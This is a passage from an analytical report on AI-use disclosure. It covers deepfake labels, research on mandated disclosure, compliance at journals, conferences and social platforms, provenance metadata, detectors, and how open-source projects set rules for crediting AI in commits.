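These warnings filled the screen for at least five seconds before the video, so a small label on a social media post would probably do less. Still, they halved the influence of a fake confession, which is the clearest benefit to audiences in any of these experiments. However, when people read that a genuine confession was a deepfake, nearly a quarter fewer of them relied on it, so a politician who really had taken a bribe would benefit from a false label on the evidence.

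### When mandated disclosure works

Lawmakers required disclosure in medicine, lending and many other fields long before they considered AI. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that such rules usually fail. A rule works only if lawmakers choose the right information, the discloser presents it well, and the audience reads it, understands it and uses it in a decision. People also receive so many notices that they sensibly ignore most of them. Lawmakers keep adding disclosure rules because each one seems cheap and hardly anyone objects to openness.

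An AI label avoids one of these problems because it is short enough for anyone to read, but it still adds to the number of notices people see. If AI plays some part in most writing and images, a universal disclosure rule would put a label on nearly everything, and people would learn to ignore the labels. A rule limited to deepfakes would produce fewer labels and give people more reason to pay attention to each one.

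Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007), a comparison of public transparency policies. They find that disclosure works when people can easily use the information in decisions they already make and those decisions give the discloser a reason to improve. Los Angeles restaurants, for example, display hygiene grades in their windows. Diners see the grade before they go in, understand it at once and can eat elsewhere, so a restaurant with a poor grade has a reason to clean its kitchen. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced after 2001 were much less effective, because they warned people of danger without explaining what to do.

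A notice on a sales chatbot resembles the restaurant grade in that it comes at the start, it is easy to understand, and the customer can respond by hanging up or asking for a human. Sales fell when chatbots identified themselves, which shows that people act on such a notice when they would otherwise have taken the caller for a human.

An AI label on a political image is more like a terrorism alert than a restaurant hygiene grade, because it raises doubt without telling viewers whether the image's claim is false. It also gives creators the wrong incentive. A restaurant can improve its grade only by becoming cleaner, but creators can avoid the label by using a misleading photograph or hiding their use of AI.

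More informative labels might do better. Some of the people Ide and colleagues interviewed wanted to know which part of a post AI had made, such as the voice or the background. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research in which readers responded better to an AI news image when the outlet said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had used AI to save money. But every added detail makes a label longer, which strengthens Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection.

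### Consent and accountability

Supporters of disclosure can reply that changing beliefs was never its only purpose. A patient who hears about the risks of an operation and goes ahead anyway has still made an informed choice. Similarly, someone who knows that a campaign's chatbot is a machine and finds its arguments convincing can't complain of being deceived. Like Dennett, Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, applies this to voters, who can't properly judge their leaders if they can't tell what they are looking at.

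This argument answers the persuasion experiments well, because they measure something that consent does not require. But it doesn't justify a label that people never notice, and it is weak where people already know what the label says. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew that the chatbot was AI, but they did not know that it had been instructed to hide its aim. For chatbots like this one, respect for people's choices is a stronger reason to disclose the purpose than to disclose that the chatbot is AI.

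The results on accountability are similar. People who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. The AI label alone did not have these effects. An AI label doesn't have to name anyone, so angry viewers may not know whom to blame. Kovalchuk bases the case for accountability mainly on the records that makers of general-purpose AI models must keep for regulators, rather than on labels.

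A duty to label does give regulators something to enforce. They can fine a consultant for leaving the label off a deepfake without proving that any voter believed it. That advantage disappears when they cannot reach the person responsible. Kovalchuk gives foreign states and people who run modified AI models on their own computers as examples. These creators are unlikely to label anything. If other people's labels have taught audiences to trust unlabelled images, these creators' fakes may become slightly more convincing.

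## Are disclosure rules obeyed?

A disclosure rule that many people ignore can leave honest people worse off and make unlabelled fakes slightly more convincing. To measure compliance, researchers need to know how many people disclosed AI involvement and how many should have. They can count disclosures in academic papers and labels on social media posts, but people who hide their AI use leave little evidence of it. Most published figures therefore show how common disclosure is rather than how many people comply.

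### Journals

Most leading journals let authors use AI for writing if they disclose it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure in January 2025, 1,529 had no policy on AI writing, 27 banned it, and 2 allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

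He and Bu first estimated how much AI writing the journals published, using the adjectives in millions of abstracts. Their method treats a batch of abstracts as a mixture of human and AI text:

*observed frequency* = (1 − *α*) × *human frequency* + *α* × *AI frequency*

Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of human-written abstracts, 5% of AI-written abstracts and 2% of the batch. The AI share of the batch, *α*, is then one quarter. The real method uses many adjectives at once. It can estimate the AI share of a large group of papers, but it can't identify which papers used AI.

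The estimated AI share rose rapidly from 2023, and just as fast in journals with policies as in those without. This is weak evidence of whether authors obey the policies, because nearly all of them allow AI writing that is disclosed.

He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. Even then, they estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI writing for every one that disclosed it.

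He and Bu probably missed some disclosures because they counted only statements in the methods or acknowledgments sections. Many journals ask for a separate statement just before the references, and a few collect the information in a submission form or cover letter. Some of the papers came from journals without a rule, and others may have appeared before their journal adopted one. Authors who used AI only to correct their grammar may not have realised they had to disclose it. The true compliance rate is therefore probably higher than one in 40, but how much higher can't be worked out from the data.

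About two-thirds of the papers with disclosures came from journals with AI policies. About 70% of all the journals had policies, so this is roughly the share we would expect if the policies made no difference. The comparison is imprecise because there were only 76 disclosures and some journals publish far more papers than others.

### Conferences

Disclosure was much more common at two computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, used an AI model to search for disclosures in 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference, and 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They found disclosures in 40% of the EMNLP papers and 64% of the ICLR papers.

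Some of the difference from He and Bu's results comes from what each study counted. Mohapatra and Pruthi included help with any research task, and for EMNLP they also searched the checklists that authors submit with their papers. The conference papers were also more recent than most of the journal papers, and computer scientists tend to be more open than other researchers about using AI. But these rates are roughly 90 and 150 times the 0.43% that He and Bu found in early 2025, so how the conferences asked for disclosure may also have mattered.

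ICLR encouraged authors to describe their AI use in a separate section of the paper, while EMNLP let them disclose it in the paper or in the Responsible NLP checklist. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), EMNLP began publishing the checklists of accepted papers that year, and misleading answers could lead to rejection without review. Both methods remind authors about disclosure while they are preparing a submission, whereas they may never read a policy on a journal's website.

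A checklist does not guarantee more disclosure, since EMNLP had one and still had a lower disclosure rate than ICLR. However, the EMNLP figure covers only accepted papers, and EMNLP authors may have used AI less.

The effect of threatening punishment is harder to assess. ICLR (2025) announced in November that it would reject papers that made extensive use of AI without disclosing it. Authors had already submitted their papers by then, so the announcement can't explain the 64% rate. But ICLR based the penalty on policies it had published earlier, and some authors may have expected one. For 2027, ICLR has made the disclosure section mandatory and added questions about AI to the submission form.

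### What researchers disclose

Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer science researchers about when disclosure is necessary. Participants rated 21 research tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary). The average rating was 2.95, but opinions varied widely. The table compares some of these ratings with the share of disclosures at each conference that mentioned the task.

| Task | Average rating | ICLR disclosures | EMNLP disclosures |
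|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data sets | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly disclosed using AI for editing, the use their colleagues least wanted to know about. This doesn't prove that they hid other uses, because far more researchers may use AI to edit text than to generate data. Editing may also be the easiest use to admit, since readers in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment trusted AI-edited abstracts about as much as human-written ones.

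Ratings also rose by about half a point when participants imagined that AI had done most of the task with little checking, and fell by almost as much when they imagined that the researcher had done most of it and checked the rest closely. The participants volunteered, so they may have had stronger opinions about disclosure than most researchers.

Some authors seem to disclose AI use only to satisfy the rule. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical three-paragraph statement in 95 ICLR submissions by unrelated authors. It says that AI polished the language and played no part in the ideas or experiments, which can hardly be accurate for all 95 projects. In a survey, 71% of participants expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of ICLR disclosures and 2% of EMNLP disclosures.

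A scan with AI-detection software suggests that many ICLR authors disclosed even minor AI help. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that the software classed 61% of submissions as mostly or entirely human-written, yet 64% disclosed AI use. Only 39% had more AI text, so if the scan was accurate, at least a quarter of all submissions disclosed AI help although humans had written most of the text. The software also found that AI had written more than half the text in 9% of the papers, but these totals don't show how many of those papers disclosed it.

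### Social media platforms

Platforms can either require users to label their own AI content or detect it and add the label themselves. The audits below tested different combinations of these methods, so their results aren't directly comparable.

| Date and place | What the researchers checked | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, TikTok | AI content in search results on two dates | 42% and 59% |
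| June 2025, Instagram | AI content in search results | 3 of 13 posts |
| October 2025, five platforms | 516 AI posts made for the audit | 33% |
| October 2025, six platforms | Misinformation with AI images or video | 16.5% |
| March 2026, five platforms | Over 200 AI images and videos made for the audit | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |

The June 2025 figures come from *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research organisation AI Forensics. The researchers collected the top 30 search results for hashtags such as #health and #pope in Spain, Germany and Poland. Two people independently judged whether each item contained AI imagery, without seeing any labels or hashtags. TikTok already required users to label realistic AI content, and the EU's Digital Services Act made very large platforms responsible for reducing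 risks from deceptive media. Article 50 of the AI Act did not yet apply.

All but one of the labelled TikTok videos carried a label or notice from the creator. TikTok had promised to label some AI content automatically, but its system contributed almost nothing in this sample. Creators labelled 53% of videos made entirely with AI and 17% of videos that mixed AI and ordinary images. Some of the unlabelled videos may not have needed a label, because TikTok's rule covered only realistic content, but over 80% of the AI content looked photorealistic.

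Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested the platforms' own labelling in October 2025. Its journalists posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled only 169 of them. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. The main commitments at the time were voluntary, including public promises by Meta, LinkedIn and Google in 2024 to help users recognise AI content.

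When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026, every platform had improved except Instagram, which labelled only 15 of 105 images. According to Meta, Instagram requires users to label realistic AI video and audio but not still images, so viewers rely on its poorly performing automatic system to label AI images.

The second October 2025 figure in the table covers more harmful content. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes a sample of posts from France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia, in which professional fact-checkers identified misinformation. Only 16.5% of the misinformation with AI images or video had a visible label. By a rough calculation from the German Instagram experiment's figures, labels begin to do more good than harm when about 17% of synthetic images carry them. The labelling rate for misinformation was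 therefore close to the break-even point.

Platforms' own totals can make compliance look better. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that users saw AI labels on more than 330 million pieces of Instagram content over 29 days in October 2024. Without the number of unlabeled AI posts, this figure can't be used to measure compliance.

### After the EU rules took effect

There is little evidence so far on whether companies have complied with Article 50 since it took effect on 2 August 2026. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes one audit of Facebook and Instagram advertisements from September. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, scanned 37,768 images and videos from searches for 509 companies. Its software flagged 3,379 files as AI-made or AI-altered. Only two of these had advertising text that mentioned AI, and none of the 971 files that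 Resemble checked for provenance metadata contained any.

The 3,377 files did not necessarily break the law. Resemble couldn't determine where most of the advertisements ran, so many may never have appeared in the EU. Article 50 requires advertisers to label deepfakes, but not every AI-generated image. Meta's archive might also have removed some metadata. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

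The software may also have flagged some authentic files. If about 35,000 of the files were authentic and the software wrongly flagged 2% of them, that would be 700 false alarms, or about a fifth of everything it flagged. Even so, disclosure was almost entirely absent, and 70% of the AI files in the main sample looked like real photographs or footage. A study that recorded where each advertisement ran and whether it needed a label would test the law much better.

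### How provenance marks get lost

For a provenance mark in a file's metadata to lead to a label, the AI tool has to add the mark, and the mark has to survive downloading, editing and uploading. The platform then has to read it and show users a label. If each of these four steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 66% of AI images would be labeled.

Real failures are often more systematic. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, produces the main standard for signed provenance metadata. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) has an older system in which a field in a photograph's ordinary metadata can record that AI made the image. The IPTC's analysis of the March 2026 audit shows which platforms recognised metadata from which tools.

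| AI tool | Type of metadata | LinkedIn | Pinterest | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | More complex version of C2PA | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | IPTC field | No | Yes | Some images |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised the output of two of the three companies, so both labelled 67% of the test content. LinkedIn did not check the IPTC field, and Pinterest could not interpret Google's version of C2PA. Instagram seems to have checked only the IPTC field, so it ignored the marks that OpenAI and Google had added. A user could therefore follow every rule and post a properly marked image, and the platform might still not label it.

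These failures should be fairly easy to fix. The IPTC recommends that AI tools write both types of metadata, so that a platform needs to read only one. Platforms also have to show the information to users. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

Better coordination won't help much with people who want to deceive. They can remove provenance marks before posting or use AI tools that don't add them. The marks are therefore best at identifying content from people who aren't trying to hide its origin, and a missing mark is not evidence that an image is real.

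### What detectors can check

Plain text copied into another document carries no file metadata, so institutions that want to check it for AI use often rely on detectors that look for patterns in the writing. The accuracy of these tools depends on the kind of writing and how much of it AI produced, so no single error rate describes them. He and Bu warn that formulaic technical prose and the English of non-native speakers can produce false positives. They also found that ZeroGPT, an online detector, tended to flag only text with strong signs of AI and could miss light AI editing.

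The statistical method used to detect AI text can't distinguish an author who used AI to polish sentences from one who used it to write the paper. If a rule requires disclosure of drafting but not of grammar correction, a detector might correctly find AI text without showing that anyone broke the rule.

Some conferences nevertheless use detectors to enforce their policies. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, worked with a detection company to check submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint. The organisers decided to reject 178 papers, or 18.4% of the total, and to request evidence of substantial human work for another 123. They ran several analyses beforehand to rule out a significant number of false positives.

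Even a low error rate can matter at this scale. The track had about 970 submissions. If 800 of them complied with the policy, a detector with a 1% error rate would wrongly flag 8 of those papers, and one with a 5% error rate would wrongly flag 40. Asking for drafts or other evidence first reduces the risk of rejecting a paper unfairly, but it takes time, and authors may not have kept any. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that an honest disclosure can also help, because it gives authors an earlier record of what they used AI for if a detector later overestimates it.

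### Which rules do people follow?

People seem more likely to disclose AI use when a rule gives them a specific place to do so during submission. The conferences did this and had far higher disclosure rates than the journals, although differences in field and measurement explain part of the gap. But a prompt alone is not enough. Kickstarter asked every creator about AI, yet well under half of the projects that mentioned AI seem to have included a disclosure.

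People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can tell that it applies and lose little by following it. On TikTok, creators labelled entirely AI-made videos about three times as often as mixed ones, perhaps because they were less sure that the rule covered a video with only a few AI images. At the conferences, authors readily disclosed AI editing, which their colleagues mostly accepted. A high disclosure rate may therefore reflect reports of minor AI use, and be weak evidence that people disclose the uses that matter most to the audience.

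Explicit promises don't guarantee compliance either. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the machine learning conference caught 398 reviewers breaking rules on AI use that they had agreed to follow. These reviewers had also submitted papers, and ICML rejected 497 papers as punishment. The rules limited AI use rather than requiring disclosure, but the case shows that an institution can impose a serious penalty when it has evidence.

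Platforms have recently begun to rely less on users' honesty. Since May 2026, YouTube has added a label when its systems detect a significant amount of photorealistic AI content that the creator didn't disclose, according to its post *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. Creators can remove a mistaken label, except in certain cases, such as when they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools. The label itself doesn't affect recommendations or earnings.

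Instagram has instead turned to penalties, announcing on 2 December 2026 that it would stop recommending users who fail to label realistic AI images and videos. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, notes that Instagram already had a labelling rule but not all creators followed it. Facebook announced limits on the reach of unlabelled AI content the same day. Creators can ask for a review if Instagram makes a mistake, but someone who used no AI could lose part of their audience while they wait. The policy is too new for anyone to know whether it will increase labelling.

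The low disclosure rate in journals suggests that a written requirement changes little if nobody enforces it. That is a weak argument for relying on voluntary promises, though, because five large platforms had made them and still labelled only a third of Indicator's first set of test posts, even though finding marked files is much easier than proving that an author used AI. Unlike the journals, EU regulators can fine companies for breaking Article 50, but how much that changes behaviour will depend on how often they check.

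## How did disclosure norms form among open-source programmers?

Disclosure laws rarely cover code, so programmers have mostly had to work out for themselves how to disclose AI help. Anyone can look through an open-source project's history to see who disclosed AI help, when they began and how others responded. These histories are unusually good evidence of how disclosure practices develop.

Most projects manage their code with Git, a program that stores each change as a commit, along with its author's name and a message explaining it. Many projects keep their repositories (their files and the full history of changes) on the website GitHub. An outsider who wants to change a project there usually opens a pull request, which is a request for the maintainers to accept one or more commits. Each pull request has its own description and discussion. Linux kernel developers send patches by email instead.

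A commit message can end with trailers, which are lines in a fixed format that software can read. For example, "Signed-off-by" names the person who certifies that they have the right to submit the code, and "Co-authored-by" credits another author. Programmers usually disclose AI help in a trailer, elsewhere in the commit message, or in the pull request description.

### Kraishan's 14,300 commits

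Kraishan searched GitHub for commits from 2023 to 2025 whose messages contained the name of an AI tool or a phrase such as "AI generated". The resulting sample had 14,300 commits from 7,393 repositories. A program with 77 text patterns then sorted the commits into four types, and its labels matched a human reader's on 91 of 100 test commits.

| Type of attribution | Example | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
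| Explicit | "generated by Copilot" | 4,215 | 29.5% |
| Implicit | "ChatGPT helped" | 142 | 1.0% |
| Mention-only | "Adding Copilot support" | 9,260 | 64.8% |
| None | No AI term | 683 | 4.8% |

Among commits that mentioned an AI tool, the share with explicit credit was 80.5% for Claude, but only 12.2% for ChatGPT, 9.0% for GitHub Copilot and 8.6% for Cursor. The monthly rate of explicit credit was close to zero in early 2024 and only 6.0% in July 2025, but it reached 58.9% that September and then settled at around 40%.

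Kraishan interprets these figures as strategic ambiguity, in which developers mention AI tools but avoid saying that AI wrote the code because they want to be honest without attracting extra scrutiny. Kraishan also takes the rise in explicit credit as a sign that a norm was forming as developers watched what their peers did and how others responded, and uses these findings to argue for bottom-up norms over universal mandates.

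### What the search missed

Kraishan searched for commits that mentioned AI, so it was inevitable that nearly all the commits in the sample (95.2%) did. Kraishan treats this figure as a sign of how widely programmers use AI, but the sample excluded those who used it without mentioning it.

The 29.5% figure is therefore the share of commits mentioning AI that explicitly credit it, not the share of AI users who disclose. Suppose programmers used AI for 10,000 commits, mentioned it in 1,000, and explicitly credited it in 300 of those. A search like Kraishan's would find only the 1,000 and give a rate of 30%, but programmers would have credited AI in just 3% of the commits they used it for.

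The mention-only group is also a poor measure of ambiguity. By design, it includes messages such as "fix copilot bug", which are about an AI product but may come from someone who used no AI. The search terms also seem to include the plain word "cursor", which programmers use for the pointer on a screen. Some of the 9,260 commits may come from people who were being vague about AI help, but the study doesn't separate them from the others. Only the 142 implicit commits clearly acknowledge help without saying that AI wrote anything.

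The sample also doesn't match the paper's description of it. Kraishan reports keeping only repositories that existed before 2023 and had at least 100 stars (bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like). Yet 92.8% of the commits came from repositories with fewer than 100 stars, and 12,283 came from repositories created in 2023 or later. Many of these repositories may be personal projects that nobody else reviews, and a line crediting AI in such a project is weak evidence of what a community expects.

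Kraishan could trace only 3,239 of the commits (22.7%) to a pull request. Of these, 311 (9.6%) included explicit credit to AI. By subtraction, the rate for the other commits was about 35%. The choice of tool explains only part of this gap. Claude was the tool in 523 of the pull requests, so even if all 311 credits were for Claude, its rate there would be 59%, compared with 80.5% overall. Programmers may therefore be more reluctant to credit AI when other people will review the code. This is better evidence for Kraishan's theory than the headline figures, although the two groups could also differ in other ways, such as when the commits were made.

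### Default attribution

Kraishan attributes the difference between Claude and Copilot to culture, and suggests that Anthropic's emphasis on transparency led Claude users to expect disclosure from each other. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code discloses its help unless the user prevents it. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that coding agents often write the commit message themselves and may add a co-author trailer or a line such as "Generated by: Claude". Copilot became popular as an editor extension that suggests code, leaving programmers to write their own commit messages and add any disclosure themselves.

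Default attribution could also explain most of the increase over time. Claude's explicit rate stayed roughly level, at between 60% and 77%, and Copilot's rose only from zero to 7.4%. If the users of each tool hardly changed their behaviour, the overall rate must have risen mainly because more of the commits mentioned Claude. Suppose Claude's rate is always 70% and the rate for all other tools is always 7%. If a share *c* of the commits mention Claude, the overall rate is

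0.70*c* + 0.07(1 − *c*)

This gives 7% with no Claude commits and 38.5% if half the commits mention Claude. The second figure is close to the level in late 2025, although no user of any tool has become more open.

The search method also makes the monthly figures less reliable. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results for each search term, so the sample contains only a fraction of the commits that mention popular tools. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 Claude Code commits in one snapshot of public code, whereas Kraishan's sample had 3,740 that mentioned Claude. The jump from 6.0% to 58.9% in two months may partly reflect which commits the search returned.

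Estimates of AI use based on these traces depend on where researchers look. Khosravani and Mockus found that OpenAI's Codex was the largest agent by pull requests but almost absent from commits, while the reverse was true of Claude Code. Most adoption studies identify agents by checking for known bot accounts, but this method found only 3.3% of the Claude Code commits. Users can also turn off an agent's signature, so a project with no visible traces may still use AI heavily (*Agentic Much?*, 2026).

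A default can still help a norm form by leading programmers to expect that others will disclose, but it isn't evidence that anyone thinks they ought to. If a company removed the co-author line from the next version of its tool, disclosure could fall sharply without any programmer changing their mind.

### How other programmers reacted

Kraishan also compared the 311 pull requests that gave AI explicit credit with 2,897 that only mentioned an AI tool.

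| Average per pull request | Explicit credit | Mention only |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 3.68 | 3.05 |
| Share of comments containing a question | 38.4% | 31.2% |
| Reviews | 1.69 | 1.45 |
| Sentiment, from −1 to +1 | −0.040 | −0.021 |

Pull requests with explicit credit received 21% more comments, and the share of comments that were questions was 23% higher. These differences are small compared with normal variation between pull requests, and the difference in reviews was not statistically significant. Both groups had sentiment scores close to neutral, measured as positive words minus negative words, divided by the total of both. Kraishan therefore concludes that other programmers were curious about AI help but not hostile to it.

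That is mildly encouraging, given how often disclosure reduces trust in other settings. However, the comparison doesn't show what a programmer risks by disclosing. That would require comparing disclosed AI code with similar undisclosed AI code, but many of the 2,897 pull requests may have concerned software that works with AI tools. The sentiment score can also miss some hostility, such as when a maintainer closes a pull request without comment.

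Relations between maintainers and contributors have also become more strained since Kraishan's data ended in late 2025. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) covers pull requests that maintainers had dismissed as "AI slop", meaning low-quality work produced with AI. Contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in only 13.9% of them, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. Maintainers closed 90.0% of these pull requests, and only 4.1% of the contributors protested. Because maintainers had already judged all of the pull requests to be poor, the study can't show whether disclosure would have improved their reception. It does show that maintainers often conclude that AI was involved when the contributor hasn't mentioned it.

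### Does the study support Kraishan's advice?

Kraishan did not compare projects that required disclosure with projects that left it to contributors, or look at what happened when a project introduced a rule, so the study can't show that voluntary norms work better than mandates. Kraishan argues that continuing ambiguity about AI's role limits what regulation can achieve, but the mention-only commits are weak evidence of such ambiguity.

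The strongest result, which concerns tool design, is that the odds of explicit credit were 27 times as high for Claude as for Copilot, after adjusting for message length. This supports Kraishan's advice to platform designers to make disclosure easier with templates, standard tags and gentle prompts, and to ask for more detail about important contributions. It could equally support legislation, since a lawmaker could conclude that the best way to increase disclosure is to make AI companies turn on attribution by default.

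So the advice to regulators is a reasonable opinion that the data neither support nor refute. It also presents community norms and mandates as alternatives, although many programming communities have responded to AI by writing their own mandates.

### Projects write their own rules

AI has made plausible pull requests much easier to write, but maintainers, many of them volunteers, still have to check and integrate them, then look after the code for years. According to *You can contribute if you* (2026), many projects that regulate AI give this imbalance as a reason. Some also worry that contributors who can't explain their code aren't learning from the work and take up time maintainers could spend mentoring others.

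Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, looked for AI policies in the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found them in 245. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of 281. They classified the policies by hand, and two of them agreed on 90% of a sample they classified independently.

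| What the policy says about contributors | Share of 281 policies |
|---|---|
| They may use AI for code, or should | 83.3% |
| They may not use AI for code | 14.9% |
| They must be closely involved, for example by reviewing and testing the code | 67.3% |
| They must disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| They need not disclose AI use | 4.6% |
| Nothing about disclosure | 46.6% |
| They are accountable for what they submit | 43.4% |

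Policies that require disclosure are thus about ten times as common as policies that explicitly make it optional. A project that bans AI has little reason to ask about disclosure, so leaving it out of a policy does not always reflect indifference. None of the 42 policies that forbid AI code required disclosure, and excluding them raises the share that require it to 57%.

Projects often back their rules with sanctions. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against AI slop, including 91 threats to close pull requests with little or no review and 39 to ban or block users. The project behind Ghostty, a terminal program, puts people who submit bad work that is clearly AI-made on a public "denouncement list" that other projects can use.

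Many projects are stricter about conversation than about code. Of the 281 policies, 27.8% forbid AI-written comments and discussion, and 13.9% permit them. The policy of Nix, a tool for installing software, is that "human communication must remain human". Maintainers can test code regardless of who or what wrote it, but an explanation in the contributor's own words helps them judge whether the contributor understands it.

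These results don't describe open source as a whole. The researchers found no AI policy in 88% of the 2,000 popular repositories, and smaller projects probably have even fewer written rules. In most projects, a contributor who wants to know whether to disclose must ask or look at what others do.

The rules are also very new. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, of which 84 dated from 2026. Maintainers had already revised 51% of the files, but only 31 of the revisions came with a clear explanation. Of those 31, eight strengthened quality controls, seven changed disclosure rules, and one discouraged contributors from naming AI agents as commit authors.

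A voluntary practice can also become compulsory as it spreads. In 2023 the Apache Software Foundation recommended, but did not require, that contributors add a "Generated-by" label to AI-made work. According to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), the OpenInfra Foundation, which supports open-source infrastructure software, adopted the label in 2025, made it mandatory, added an "Assisted-by" label for lighter help and told reviewers to check for both labels.

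When programmers set their own rules, they often made disclosure mandatory. Unlike a disclosure law, these rules bind only people who want to contribute to a particular project, and maintainers can rewrite them within weeks. This partly supports Kraishan's preference for rules that communities can adapt, but not the idea that communities will prefer voluntary disclosure.

### One commit, several verdicts

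The projects have not settled on one form of disclosure. Hora and colleagues found 105 places for disclosure in the policies, of which 68 were pull request descriptions and 28 were commit messages. Some projects ask for a description of how the contributor used AI, some for the tool's name, and a few for the exact version of the model. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied 67 prominent projects and also found scattered responses with no shared framework.

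Suppose a programmer accepts Claude Code's default and submits a commit with a "Co-Authored-By" line naming Claude, but doesn't mention AI anywhere else. The table shows how the commit would fare under six policies that Hora and colleagues quote, as they stood in August 2026.

| Project | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kafka (data streaming) | Add a "Co-Authored-By", "Generated-by" or similar trailer | Complies |
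| Python (programming language) | Disclosure in the pull request is welcome but not required | Complies |
| Deno (runs JavaScript programs) | Disclose in the pull request description | Not enough |
| RustPython (a version of Python) | Use "Assisted-by" with the tool and model; do not use "Co-authored-by" | Breaks the rule |
| Requests (a Python library for web requests) | Remove any AI co-author tag | Breaks the rule |
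| yt-dlp (video downloader) | Do not use AI for any contribution | Breaks the rule |

Deno takes almost the opposite approach to Requests. It tells contributors there is no penalty for using AI, but it rejects pull requests if maintainers suspect undisclosed use. In the earlier example of the ten illustrators, people hid their AI use because disclosing it lost them sales. Deno tries to reverse those incentives by penalizing concealment instead of disclosure.

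The weakness of Deno's rule is that a pull request can be rejected on suspicion, even if the contributor used no AI. Better detection might help. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports that software can tell five major agents apart by distinctive patterns in their pull requests. But all 33,580 pull requests in the study came from those agents, so it doesn't show how often the software would mistake a person's work for AI's. Still, a mistaken rejection does less harm than a fine would, and the contributor can often clear it up by answering questions about the code.

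The Requests project allows AI help but makes contributors remove AI co-author tags and "take full ownership of every line". The rule reflects the view that people should answer for their work rather than for their tools. Contributors can still mention AI in the pull request, but they can't list it as an author. A law requiring an AI credit on every commit would override the project's deliberate choice.

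Projects also differ in how much AI help triggers the duty to disclose. Keras, a machine-learning library, requires disclosure if a contributor used an AI agent "in any capacity". Actual, a budgeting program, asks for it only when AI generated a significant portion of the work. Godot, a game engine, presumes that changes of under 15 lines are trivial. PicoClaw, itself largely AI-built, requires every contributor to choose one of three labels: "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" or "mostly human-written". Someone who contributes to several projects has to check each one's rules, and may have to check them again a few months later in case they have changed.

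### The Linux kernel changes its mind

The Linux kernel's developers wrote a disclosure rule, narrowed it and then agreed to drop it, all within about a year. LWN, a Linux news site, reported that in 2025 Sasha Levin first disclosed AI help with a "Co-developed-by" tag, and another developer suggested "Assisted-by" instead. Levin then drafted a policy based on that year's maintainers' meeting, and it came out with Linux 7.0. Under the policy, contributors were asked to name the AI tool and the model version. A patch to the kernel's contributor guide included a warning that leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work".

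On 1 July 2026, Christian Brauner proposed a compromise that would replace the model's name in disclosures with "LLM" (large language model). Brauner would have preferred no disclosure requirement at all, partly because few people outside the core group of contributors seemed to follow it.

Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied with two reasons for recording the model. Developers could find the commits a model had helped to make if a court ruled that the model had infringed copyright, or if it turned out to produce a particular kind of security flaw. He did not know whether either would ever prove useful. He also counted 706 commits with the tag in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. Nobody knew how many of the others had used AI, but Corbet thought that many people were ignoring the rule and that the project should enforce it seriously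 or drop it.

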